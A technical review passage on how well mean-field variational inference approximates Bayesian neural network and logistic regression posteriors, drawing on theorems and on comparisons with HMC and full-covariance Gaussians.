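*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) gives two criteria for getting the spread of a network's predictions right. The family of approximations must contain a member whose predictions share the relevant features of the exact ones, and training must select such a member. The paper shows that approximations that treat the weights as independent can fail the first criterion in networks with one hidden layer and the second in deeper networks.

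### The limit for one hidden layer

The feature they study is in-between uncertainty, meaning that a model is less certain between two groups of training data than at the groups themselves. Take a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and give every weight and bias an independent Gaussian. Let A and B be two inputs and R a point on the straight line between them. Theorem 1 of Foong and colleagues is

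Var[f(R)] ≤ Var[f(A)] + Var[f(B)]

if either of these conditions holds:

- The line from A to B passes through the origin, and R is closer to the origin than both A and B.
- The line from A to B crosses the plane where one input coordinate is zero, at a right angle, and R is closer to that plane than both A and B.

When the network has a single input, and A = −1 and B = 1, the theorem covers every point between A and B. If the output's standard deviation is 0.1 at both points, it is at most √0.02 ≈ 0.14 anywhere between them. A wider layer, a different prior or a better optimiser can't change this limit.

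The proof splits the variance according to its source. Write the network as f(x) = Σ wᵢψ(aᵢ(x)) + b, where ψ is the ReLU and aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, and let U stand for all the weights and biases of the first layer. The law of total variance gives

Var[f] = E[ Var(f | U) ] + Var[ E(f | U) ]

For fixed U the hidden units have fixed values, and the output weights are independent, so the inner variance in the first term is Σ Var(wᵢ)ψ(aᵢ)² + Var(b). Each ψ(aᵢ)² is zero on one side of a boundary and a parabola on the other, so it is convex in x. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, and between any two points a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points.

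The second term equals Σ E(wᵢ)² Var[ψ(aᵢ)], because the hidden units have independent incoming weights. This sum need not be convex, but on the lines that the theorem covers, a unit's variance at R is no larger than at B if its average input rises towards B, and no larger than at A if its average input rises towards A. Summing over the units and adding the first term gives the bound.

This limit depends on the output weights being independent. Correlated weights would add covariance terms to the first sum, and negative terms could cancel the variance at the data but not in the gap. If Monte Carlo dropout doesn't drop inputs, the second term is zero and the limit is tighter, so the variance in the gap can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends.

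### Two clusters of data and a gap

The approximation is at fault for missing in-between uncertainty only if the exact posterior has it. Foong and colleagues tested whether it does, using a network of 50 hidden units and two clusters of training points in the plane, around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Their references were HMC with 250,000 samples and a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With suitably scaled priors and Gaussian noise, a network's exact posterior over functions approaches such a process as its layers widen, and this limit can be computed exactly for small data sets.

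HMC and the limiting process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The variational fit and Monte Carlo dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them. This overconfidence therefore comes from the approximation, not from the model or its prior.

An ordinary test set may not reveal poor uncertainty estimates in gaps between training examples. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) sorted the examples in standard regression data sets by one input variable at a time, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On two of the data sets, energy and naval, variational training with independent weights did about as badly as a single ordinary network, and dozens or hundreds of nats worse than a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights.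 On the usual random splits, it had been among the best methods.

The theorem weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, point out that inside a box around the origin it only limits the variance to the sum of the variances at the corners. With ten inputs there are 1,024 corners, so the theorem allows the variance in the middle to be 1,024 times the average at the corners. The result also depends on where the origin lies, and in classification it applies to each logit but not to the predicted class. But Foong and colleagues found the same overconfidence between random clusters with five inputs, on lines that the theorem doesn't cover.

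### What a second hidden layer can represent

This limit does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function g and any continuous, non-negative variance function h on a closed and bounded region, some ReLU network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights has a predictive mean and variance arbitrarily close to g and h. In their construction, nearly all weights have variances close to zero, so the hidden units are practically fixed functions of the input. One unit in the second hidden layer computes g, shifted so that it is never negative, and its output weight is almost exactly 1. Another computes √h, and its output weight w has mean 0 and variance 1. The output bias removes the shift, so the network computes about g(x) + w√h(x), which has mean g(x) and variance h(x).

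All the randomness in this network comes from the single number w, so its errors at different inputs rise and fall together. The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input but not the correlations between inputs. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to the whole distribution at each input, again for two hidden layers and unlimited width.

They also explain how depth can take the place of correlated weights. Without activation functions, a network with three weight matrices is equivalent to a single layer with the matrix W₃W₂W₁. The entries of this product are correlated even if the entries of the three factors are all independent. Any two entries of the product can covary because each uses the whole middle matrix, whereas in Toure and Stephens' product of two matrices, weights that share neither a row nor a column have zero covariance. The matrix-variate Gaussian is the special case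 in which W₁ and W₃ are constant and the entries of W₂ are independent with variance 1.

Three layers can't reproduce every covariance matrix. Three 100 × 100 layers have 60,000 means and variances in total, while an unrestricted covariance matrix for one such layer has about 50 million separate entries. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same kind of correlation can arise in a small region around each input if the activation function is piecewise linear and has no segment where its output stays at zero.

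Their evidence on actual posteriors comes from a two-class toy problem and networks with about 1,000 weights and one to ten hidden layers. They ran HMC, fitted a full Gaussian to the main peak of the samples, and measured its KL divergence from the matching Gaussian with independent weights. The divergence was large for one hidden layer and fell rapidly with depth. However, they started every HMC chain at the optimum of a fit with independent weights, which may favour peaks that such a fit describes well. The samples from the deepest ReLU networks are also doubtful, because accuracy fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten.

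Farquhar and colleagues also cite published ImageNet results in which correlations between weights seemed to matter little. On the same architecture, VOGN, which treats weights as independent, had a log-loss of 1.37, and noisy K-FAC, which models correlations within layers, had 1.44. In SWAG, replacing a diagonal covariance with a low-rank one hardly changed accuracy or log-loss, but it halved the ECE, from 0.057 to 0.028 on one network and from 0.046 to 0.020 on another. Farquhar and colleagues call the diagonal version's ECE marginally worse, which understates a twofold difference.

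### What training selects

The networks in these existence proofs have a poor ELBO because they need many weights with almost no variance. Under a standard Gaussian prior, each weight with a standard deviation of 0.001 adds at least 6.4 nats to the KL divergence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result doesn't show that variational training will find such a solution.

To see what variational learning finds in practice, Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units on the two clusters. They compared the fit's standard deviation with that of the limiting Gaussian process at 300 points along the line between the clusters. The fitted standard deviation was often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers didn't bring the fit closer to the Gaussian process.

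To test whether the optimiser was the cause, they started training from a good solution. They first fitted a network with two hidden layers directly to the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, which gave it in-between uncertainty. They then replaced this objective with the negative ELBO in small steps and trained for another 100,000 iterations, and the in-between uncertainty disappeared. This suggests that the objective is at least partly the cause, because a distribution with nearly the right predictions can be further from the posterior, in KL divergence over the weights, than one with the wrong predictions.

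Farquhar and colleagues got some in-between uncertainty from a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, though less than HMC gives. But they tried temperatures between 0.1 and 100 to balance the prior against the data and used 65, so the fit did not minimise the ordinary negative ELBO. They also report only a single run.

The missing uncertainty matters in practice when a model's uncertainty is used to choose its training data. Foong and colleagues tested this on the naval data set, which has 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They started each model with five labelled examples, then 50 times added the example whose prediction was least certain. The table gives the final root-mean-square test error. Always predicting the mean would score about 1.

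| Method and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Limiting Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Independent weights, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Independent weights, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty cut the error by about two thirds with the exact limit, but made it six times larger with independent weights and one hidden layer. In the second case, the method kept sampling the outer clusters and never chose an example from those nearest the origin, which lie between the others. Adding hidden layers made the choices less harmful, but even with four they were no better than random.

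### Units that training switches off

Trippe and Turner found another way a lower negative ELBO can go with worse predictions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on the Boston housing data. In 39 of the units, the output weight ended up at almost exactly zero with very little variance, and the incoming weights returned to the prior, so only 11 units still affected the prediction. They call this over-pruning.

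The KL term explains why training switches some units off. This data set has 13 inputs, so each unit has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. With a standard Gaussian prior, an outgoing weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the KL term. The incoming weights no longer affect the output, so they can return to the prior, where they add nothing. In a unit that stays active, 13 incoming weights with standard deviations of 0.1 add at least 23.5 nats. Switching the unit off therefore lowers the KL term by at least 19 nats, and training does so unless keeping the unit active improves the fit by more than that.

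With few data, the exact posterior leaves most output weights very uncertain, whereas the variational fit gives them values near zero with little uncertainty. To rule out bad optimisation as the cause, Trippe and Turner generated data from a random 50-unit network and started the fit at the true weights. Training still switched off many units, though fewer when there were more data. The fitted functions had a few steps, one for each unit that remained active.

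It is less clear how much switching units off harms predictions. Trippe and Turner compared learned variances with a simpler method on six small regression data sets. The simpler method gives the weights fixed noise, so it can't switch units off. Its log-loss was clearly lower only on the yacht data (0.70 against 1.00), and on the other five sets the two methods were within about two standard errors of each other. A Gaussian with full covariance within each layer did worse than one with independent weights on five of the six sets, although it includes independent weights as a special case. Trippe and Turner could not use the local reparameterisation trick for the full-covariance Gaussian, so noisier gradients may explain part of its poor results.

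### Very wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that under certain conditions the predictions of any optimal fit with independent weights converge to those of the prior as the network's width H grows, apart from a constant shift if the output has a bias. The exact posterior converges to a Gaussian process that does fit the data. These results are for regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance and a fixed data set. The network is fully connected, of any depth, with standard Gaussian priors and each layer's sum divided by the square root of H. The activation function must be odd, meaning that φ(−a) = −φ(a), and have a bounded slope. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, and so does the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant. For classification with a logistic likelihood, the proof covers the mean and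 variance of the logit but not its whole distribution.

A small case shows why. Take one input fixed at 1, no biases and no activation function, so that f = (1/√H) Σ wᵢuᵢ. Because the weights are independent, the mean prediction is (1/√H) Σ E[wᵢ]E[uᵢ]. The KL divergence from the prior is at least half the sum of all the squared means, and half of a² + b² is never less than |ab|. A mean prediction of 1 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least √H nats, which is 10 nats with 100 units and 100 nats with 10,000. Setting q equal to the prior makes the KL divergence zero, so the best q never has a KL divergence larger than its gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior. For a given data set, that gain has a limit that doesn't depend on the width. Beyond some width, moving the mean prediction a given distance from zero would therefore add more to the KL divergence than it could add to the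 expected log-likelihood.

This argument does not apply to ReLU units, because their average output under the prior is not zero. In the same example it is 0.40. If every output weight has a mean of 2.5/√H and everything else stays at the prior, the mean prediction is 1 and the KL divergence from the prior is 3.1 nats at any width. But this solution can produce only one shape of function. With first-layer weights at the prior, the average output of a ReLU unit depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so it is the same for x and −x. Coker and colleagues built a data set with the matching shape, and a ReLU network with about four million units fitted it. On a data set of two ordinary observations, the same kind of network stayed close to the prior. In all their tests, with either kind of activation, the fit to the data got worse as the width grew.

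Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their proof gives no useful bound at the widths people use. For one hidden layer, the guarantee requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of examples, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. When data are scarce, the effect can appear at much smaller widths. With two observations, at −1 and +1, mean predictions were within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width exceeded 1,000. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which includes its own width experiments, advises using sigmoid units with independent weights only where a network of limited width is enough.

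### How far this applies to networks in use

Theorem 1 covers few of the networks in use today, because most have more than one hidden layer. The experiments on deeper networks are more relevant, but they used layers of 50 units, few input variables and little data. Foong and colleagues say their findings matter most for regression with few input variables. For such problems, the evidence against treating the weights as independent is strong. For large image classifiers, nobody has an exact posterior to compare with. The ImageNet results show good predictions, but they don't establish that the uncertainty is right in gaps between training data.

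The results from Coker and colleagues and from Trippe and Turner apply to fits at or near the optimum of the ordinary ELBO, but practical training often departs from these conditions. Many users give the KL term less weight, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the prior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) examines how quickly that weight must fall as a linear network widens, and whether one schedule can restore both the mean and the variance. IVON normally keeps the full KL term, but its variances can still depend on their initial values when training ends, as in the GPT-2 runs described earlier. Such a fit may not have reached the optimum that the theorems describe.

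IVON also uses independent Gaussians, so Theorem 1 applies to it whenever a network has one hidden ReLU layer. If IVON gives in-between uncertainty on the lines that the theorem covers, the network must be deeper or use a different activation function. IVON's intervals can also be too wide everywhere. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows two networks of depth 2 trained with IVON, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512. Both means fit the data reasonably well, but the larger network has much wider intervals. A wide interval in the gap is therefore weak evidence of in-between uncertainty unless the intervals at the data are narrow and HMC or the limiting Gaussian process gives a similar pattern.

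## Logistic regression with the best Gaussian as the yardstick

When a variational method does badly on a network, the cause may be the restricted form of q, poor optimisation, or both. In logistic regression we can separate these causes, because an ordinary optimiser can find the Gaussian with the lowest negative ELBO. We can fit one Gaussian with a full covariance matrix and another with independent weights, then compare them to measure how much worse the fit gets when q ignores correlations.

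### Why the best Gaussian can be computed

For a training example with inputs x and predicted probability p, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which is never negative in any direction. A Gaussian prior with precision k adds kI to this matrix. *Leave Pima Indians alone* (Chopin and Ridgway, 2015) explains that the log posterior is therefore concave everywhere. A heavy-tailed Cauchy prior does not guarantee concavity, but the usual search for the posterior's peak still converged on most of the paper's data sets.

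The fitting problem inherits this property. Write a draw from q as w = m + Qε, where Q is a lower-triangular matrix with QQᵀ = S. For any fixed ε, the negative log posterior at w is a convex function of m and Q, so its average over ε is convex too. The only other term in the negative ELBO that varies is −ln|Q|, which is also convex. The argument still holds when the off-diagonal entries of Q are set to zero, so finding the best fit with independent weights is also a convex problem. Xu and Campbell (2021) prove the general result in *The computational asymptotics of Gaussian variational inference and the Laplace approximation*. They also show that the problem can stay non-convex in other models, even if the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the data grow.

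The optimiser still has to average ln(1 + eᵃ) over the Gaussian logit a of each example, and this average has no closed form. A popular shortcut, which Jaakkola and Jordan published in 2000, replaces ln(1 + eᵃ) with a quadratic upper bound. In *Logistic Variational Bayes Revisited*, Komodromos, Evangelou and Filippi (2024) compared it with a tighter bound on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 examples and 25 correlated inputs. With the tighter bound, the median ELBO was −256 for a full covariance and −264 for independent weights. With the quadratic bound and a full covariance, it was −277. The shortcut lowered the median ELBO by about 21 nats, while ignoring every correlation between weights lowered it by only 8. A full Gaussian is a fair yardstick only if the optimiser has minimised the actual negative ELBO.

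### The experiment on four data sets

Mishkin and colleagues used the two best fits to judge SLANG, which adds L directions of correlation to a diagonal precision matrix. They computed both fits with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients. The data sets differ widely in size and prior strength.

| Data set | Classes | Features | Training examples | Prior precision |
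|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | handwritten 3 or 5 | 256 | 884 | 25 |
| a1a | high or low income | 123 | 1,605 | 2.8 |
| Australian | credit approved or refused | 14 | 345 | 0.00001 |
| Breast Cancer | benign or malignant | 10 | 341 | 1 |

The results for three of the datasets are averages over 20 random splits into equal training and test halves. The a1a results come from the single fixed split supplied with that dataset. SLANG and the other stochastic methods ran for 10,000 passes through the data and drew 12 samples of the weights at each step.

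The next table gives the negative ELBO, the test log-loss and a symmetric KL divergence (combining both directions) from the best full Gaussian. Lower is better for all three.

| Data set and measure | Independent weights, best fit | SLANG, L = 1 | SLANG, L = 5 | SLANG, L = 10 | Full Gaussian, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, negative ELBO | 0.267 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 0.186 |
| USPS, log-loss | 0.138 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.130 |
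| USPS, KL | 71 | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| a1a, negative ELBO | 0.383 | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.373 | 0.368 |
| a1a, log-loss | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| a1a, KL | 129 | 31 | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Australian, negative ELBO | 0.593 | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.559 |
| Australian, log-loss | 0.341 | 0.342 | 0.339 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Australian, KL | 1,946 | 332 | 84 | 17 | 0 |
| Breast Cancer, negative ELBO | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
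| Breast Cancer, log-loss | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| Breast Cancer, KL | 7.8 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0 |

On USPS, independent weights give a negative ELBO 0.081 worse than the full Gaussian's. Adding one direction of correlation closes about 70% of this gap, and adding ten closes about 91%. The log-loss falls by only 0.008 over the whole range, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct digit from 87.1% to 87.8%.

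The ELBO values appear to be averages per training example. On USPS, the total gap is 72 nats if the training set had 884 examples, or 63 if it had 770, the number Mishkin and colleagues give in their main text. The gap is 24 nats on a1a, 12 on Australian and 4 on Breast Cancer. The KL figures support reading the ELBO values as averages. When two Gaussians are nearly the same, their KL divergence is nearly equal in both directions, so it should be close to the difference in total ELBO. For SLANG with ten directions on Breast Cancer, the two values are 0.64 and 0.68 nats.

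### Errors from rank, curvature and training

SLANG falls short of the best Gaussian partly because its rank is limited and partly because it replaces the true curvature with squared gradients. Mishkin and colleagues also ran a full-covariance version with the same replacement. On USPS it ended 2.3 nats above the best Gaussian, over a third of the 6-nat gap for SLANG with ten directions. On Breast Cancer, the replacement accounts for the whole gap at ten directions. That model has ten features, so ten directions already allow an unrestricted covariance, and SLANG and the full-covariance version reached the same negative ELBO of 0.1107.

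Incomplete training also adds error when the weights are treated as independent. On three data sets, stochastic training with exact second derivatives came within 0.001 of the best fit. On Australian, it was still at 0.613 after the 10,000 passes, compared with 0.593 for the best fit, and its KL divergence was about 20,300 instead of 1,946. This error comes largely from slow training rather than from assuming independence, but comparing only the stochastic methods would not have shown that.

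The yardstick has a small numerical error. On the Australian dataset, the full-covariance method with exact second derivatives reached 0.5583, slightly below the best Gaussian's 0.5589, which should be the lowest. The difference is about 0.2 nats in total, too small to affect any of these comparisons.

### Why log-loss hardly changes

Mishkin and colleagues found that the means of all the methods match closely, so their predictions can differ only through the variance of the logit. A short calculation puts an upper bound on how much this variance can change the predictions on inputs like the training data.

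Let pₙ be the predicted probability for training example n and sₙ² the variance of its logit. The identity from linear regression holds for both best fits, with pₙ(1 − pₙ) in place of one over the noise variance:

Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)sₙ² + k Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) = P

where P is the number of weights and pₙ(1 − pₙ) stands for its average over q. Neither term is negative, so in both cases the average of pₙ(1 − pₙ)sₙ² over the N examples is at most P/N.

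Averaging over the weights instead of using their mean changes a predicted probability by roughly ½p(1 − p)|1 − 2p|s². The average change is therefore less than about P/(2N), however the weights are correlated. This limit is 0.015 on Breast Cancer, 0.02 on Australian, 0.04 on a1a and 0.14 on USPS. USPS has the most weights per example, and it is the only set where the improvement in log-loss clearly exceeds the reported uncertainty (0.008, with an uncertainty of 0.002 on each average).

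The a1a results show that a good log-loss is weak evidence of an accurate approximation. The stochastic fit with independent weights had a KL divergence of 221 nats and a log-loss of 0.3389, while the full Gaussian with exact second derivatives had a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and a log-loss of 0.3385. The calculation doesn't apply to inputs unlike the training data, which Mishkin and colleagues did not test in this experiment.

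### Uncertain weights that look certain

The fitted variances are wrong in their order as well as their size. On USPS, independent weights gave high variances where the full Gaussian had low ones, and vice versa. Adding just one direction of correlation corrected this. Mishkin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the usual shrinkage, but shrinking all variances by the same factor would leave their order unchanged, so to reverse it, shrinkage has to be stronger for some weights than for others.

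An invented example with three inputs shows how this can happen. Inputs A and B always have the same value, and C is unrelated to them. Suppose the prior precision is 1, and the data add 10 to the diagonal precision entries for A and B, 10 to the entry that links them, and 5 to the diagonal entry for C.

| Weight | True variance | Variance with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.09 |
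| B | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Only the prior constrains the difference between the weights of A and B. Treating the weights as independent makes these two look like the best-known weights, when they are the least known. Adding one direction, (1, 1, 0), to the precision matrix reproduces the true variances exactly. Neighbouring pixels in a scanned digit resemble each other as A and B do, though they are not identical.

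The KL divergence gives a rough estimate of the average shrinkage in variance. If the posterior is Gaussian and the fitted variances follow the 1/Λᵢᵢ rule, the two directions of the divergence add up to half the sum of (true variance/fitted variance − 1) over the weights. The reported figure must be an average of the two directions, because on USPS it is about as large as the ELBO gap, which corresponds to only one direction. The ratio of true to fitted variance, averaged over the weights, is then about 2 on USPS, 4 on Breast Cancer, 5 on a1a and over 500 on Australian, where the ELBO gap of 12 nats hardly reflects it. The prior on Australian has a standard deviation of 316, so any combination of weights that the data barely constrain has an enormous variance, and an approximation with independent weights misses nearly all of it.

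Ignoring correlations between weights can also make predictions too uncertain. Komodromos and colleagues fitted a model of soil liquefaction, in which an earthquake makes wet ground lose its strength. They used five features and 1.7 million observations from 24 earthquakes. The 95% intervals were 0.0335 wide with independent weights and 0.0121 wide with a full covariance. Both models ranked sites equally well on the held-out earthquake, with an AUROC of 0.857.

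### Why ten directions fell short on a1a

On a1a, SLANG with ten directions closed only 64% of the ELBO gap. It failed to reproduce the covariances of the best Gaussian and got the variances right for only some of the weights. Mishkin and colleagues blame the size of the problem, which they give as 1,605 dimensions, but that is the number of training examples. Their list of data sets gives 123 features for a1a, fewer than half as many as for USPS.

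A more likely explanation is that the data constrain many separate combinations of weights on a1a and few on USPS. The pixels of a digit carry much of the same information, and the strong prior on USPS already determines most directions. The a1a features are mostly yes-or-no indicators for categories such as occupation, and the prior on a1a is nine times weaker. SLANG's diagonal correction for the omitted curvature then narrows the distribution in every direction, including those the data don't constrain. Mishkin and colleagues expect a higher rank to help, which also fits this explanation, but they did not try one.

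### From the best Gaussian to the exact posterior

All these divergences are measured from the best Gaussian, which is itself an approximation. To find out how good that approximation is, Komodromos and colleagues ran HMC on their simulated data for 30,000 iterations and discarded the first 25,000. The table gives medians for the data sets with 1,000 examples. Coverage is the share of the 95% intervals for the logit that contain the true value.

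| Method | Coverage | Interval width | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.8% | 2.66 | 0.977 |
| Full Gaussian | 94.9% | 2.66 | 0.977 |
| Independent weights | 90.4% | 2.42 | 0.977 |
| Full Gaussian, quadratic bound | 72.3% | 1.66 | 0.977 |

The full Gaussian is practically indistinguishable from HMC on these measures. Independent weights make the intervals 9% narrower, and the quadratic bound makes them 38% narrower despite its full covariance matrix. The AUROC is the same for all four, so it doesn't reflect these differences. *Manifold Gaussian Variational Bayes on the Precision Matrix* (2022) likewise reports a logistic regression in which the means, variances and covariances of a full Gaussian closely match those from sampling.

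Katsevich and Rigollet (2023), in *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference*, explain this agreement and compare the best Gaussian with the Laplace approximation. Their bounds have the following orders, omitting constants. Errors in the mean and covariance are relative to the posterior's width.

| Error in | Best Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any set of weights | P/√N | P/√N |
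| Covariance | P²/N | P²/N |
| Mean | (P/√N)³ | P/√N |

The best Gaussian, q, estimates the posterior mean so well because, averaged over q, the slope of the log posterior is zero and its curvature matches the precision of q. The largest remaining difference between the log posterior and log q is then a cubic term, which describes skew but, to first order, does not move the posterior mean away from the mean of q. The Laplace approximation matches the slope and curvature only at the peak, so it misses how far skew moves the mean from the peak.

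In a simulation with two weights and 100 to 1,000 examples, doubling the data halved the Laplace approximation's error in the mean and cut the best Gaussian's error in the mean to a quarter. Doubling the data also cut both methods' covariance errors to about a quarter.

For logistic regression, the theorem assumes that the model is correct, the true weights are bounded, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and P/√N is below a constant that Katsevich and Rigollet don't specify, where P is the number of weights and N is the number of examples. N must therefore be large compared with P². On Breast Cancer, P² is 100 and N is 341, and on Australian they are 196 and 345. P² is much larger than N on a1a (15,129 against 1,605) and USPS (65,536 against 884), so the theorem gives no guarantee for either. It also doesn't cover approximations that treat the weights as independent, whose accuracy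 Katsevich and Rigollet describe as unknown.

These are upper bounds, however, and the prior can matter more than the sample size. For a model with one weight and a single training example, which has input 1 and belongs to class 1, numerical calculation gives the results below for two priors. The last row for each prior is the averaged probability of class 1 for the same input.

| Prior variance | Quantity | Exact posterior | Best Gaussian | Laplace |
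|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.401 |
| 1 | standard deviation | 0.911 | 0.910 | 0.898 |
| 1 | probability | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.585 |
| 100,000 | mean | 252 | 284 | 9 |
| 100,000 | standard deviation | 191 | 103 | 99 |
| 100,000 | probability | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.54 |

With the narrow prior, the posterior is close to a Gaussian even though there is only one example. With the wide prior, the example rules out most negative weights but hardly distinguishes between large positive ones, so the posterior is roughly half of a bell curve. The best Gaussian has little more than half the correct standard deviation, yet it predicts this input almost perfectly. The Laplace approximation is centred near the edge of the half bell, and its averaged prediction is close to 50%.

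Mishkin and colleagues used the wide prior for the Australian dataset. If the data there constrain some combination of weights from one side only, the best Gaussian, which serves as the yardstick, may be far from the posterior. The prior for USPS is 2.5 million times more precise, so the posterior is probably much closer to a Gaussian, despite the large P²/N. Mishkin and colleagues did not compare either fit with sampling.

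Gaussian process classification is a test case with many unknowns. It has a separate unknown logit for every training example, so P is at least as large as N. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) compared many approximations with long sampling runs. Some predicted well although their estimates of the model evidence were poor. The paper recommends expectation propagation (EP) in almost all cases unless computing time is very limited. EP also produces a Gaussian, but it replaces one likelihood factor at a time with a Gaussian factor, adjusted to match the mean and covariance that the true factor would give. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen) also found advantages for EP over Laplace, with sampling as the reference. The Gaussian with the lowest negative ELBO is therefore not necessarily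 the most useful one.

The choice of data sets limits what such comparisons can establish. Chopin and Ridgway criticise the habit of testing new methods on small sets such as the Pima Indians diabetes data, which has eight inputs, because very simple methods are hard to beat there. They find that few methods remain competitive when there are about 100 inputs. By that standard, Australian and Breast Cancer are easy, while USPS and a1a are more demanding. A long sampling run on USPS and a1a would be the most useful addition to Mishkin and colleagues' results, because theory doesn't guarantee that the best Gaussian is close to the posterior.

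## Networks compared with sampled posteriors

In a network with hidden layers, even the best Gaussian approximation can be far from the posterior, so the reference for comparison has to come from sampling, usually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Nobody can prove that a particular HMC run was long enough to reach the exact posterior, and every step of the simulation needs the gradient over all the training data.

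### How far one can trust an HMC run

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on two networks, using 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips). One was a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet-20) for CIFAR-10, and the other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They used 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 training images, without random cropping or mirroring. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its minibatch.

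Izmailov and colleagues set the length of HMC's simulated motion to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation. At that length, the end point would be independent of the starting point if the posterior were a Gaussian as wide as the prior. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 steps, and each step requires a full pass through the data. Three chains, each with 50 discarded and 240 kept samples, therefore made about 61 million passes, compared with 500 for an ordinary training run of the same network.

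Convergence was checked with a statistic called R̂, which compares b, the variance of the chains' averages for some quantity, with W, the average variance within a chain. For three long chains, R̂ is about 1 + (4/3)(b/W), so a value below 1.1 means that b is less than 7.5% of W. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

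Different regions of the posterior can give the same predictions, because many of its peaks are copies of each other. However, Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect a region with different predictions if all three chains missed it.

### Distances on CIFAR-10

Agreement and total variation measure how close other methods came to HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same class highest. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. If HMC gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image and another method gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the total variation for that image is ½(0.2 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.2.

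The variational method was mean-field variational inference, which here fitted a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. SGLD and SGHMC in the table are samplers that use minibatch gradients and skip HMC's acceptance test, so they need far less computation than HMC but are biased. The cyclical version of SGHMC repeatedly raises and lowers its step size.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
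|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

Two sets of HMC samples differ by 0.074, as the HMC row shows, and this is roughly how close a perfect method could come. The mean-field fit closes 47% of the gap between a single network and that level, and the deep ensemble closes 65%. The ensemble is therefore closer than the mean-field fit to the Bayesian prediction, although building it involves no posterior. The cyclical sampler is closer than either of them.

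The 50 networks in the ensemble took 25,000 passes through the data, while the mean-field fit took only 800, including 500 to train the ordinary network that supplied its starting means. Izmailov and colleagues did not test an average of several mean-field fits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm comes from treating weights as independent and how much from covering only one peak of the posterior.

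HMC also had the best accuracy and log-loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and IMDB. Izmailov and colleagues show each method's log-loss and ECE in charts, but they give exact numbers for some shorter HMC runs. On IMDB, 80 samples from one chain had 86.6% accuracy, a log-loss of 0.311 and an ECE of 0.029. On CIFAR-10, 50 iterations at the chosen step size gave a log-loss of 0.331.

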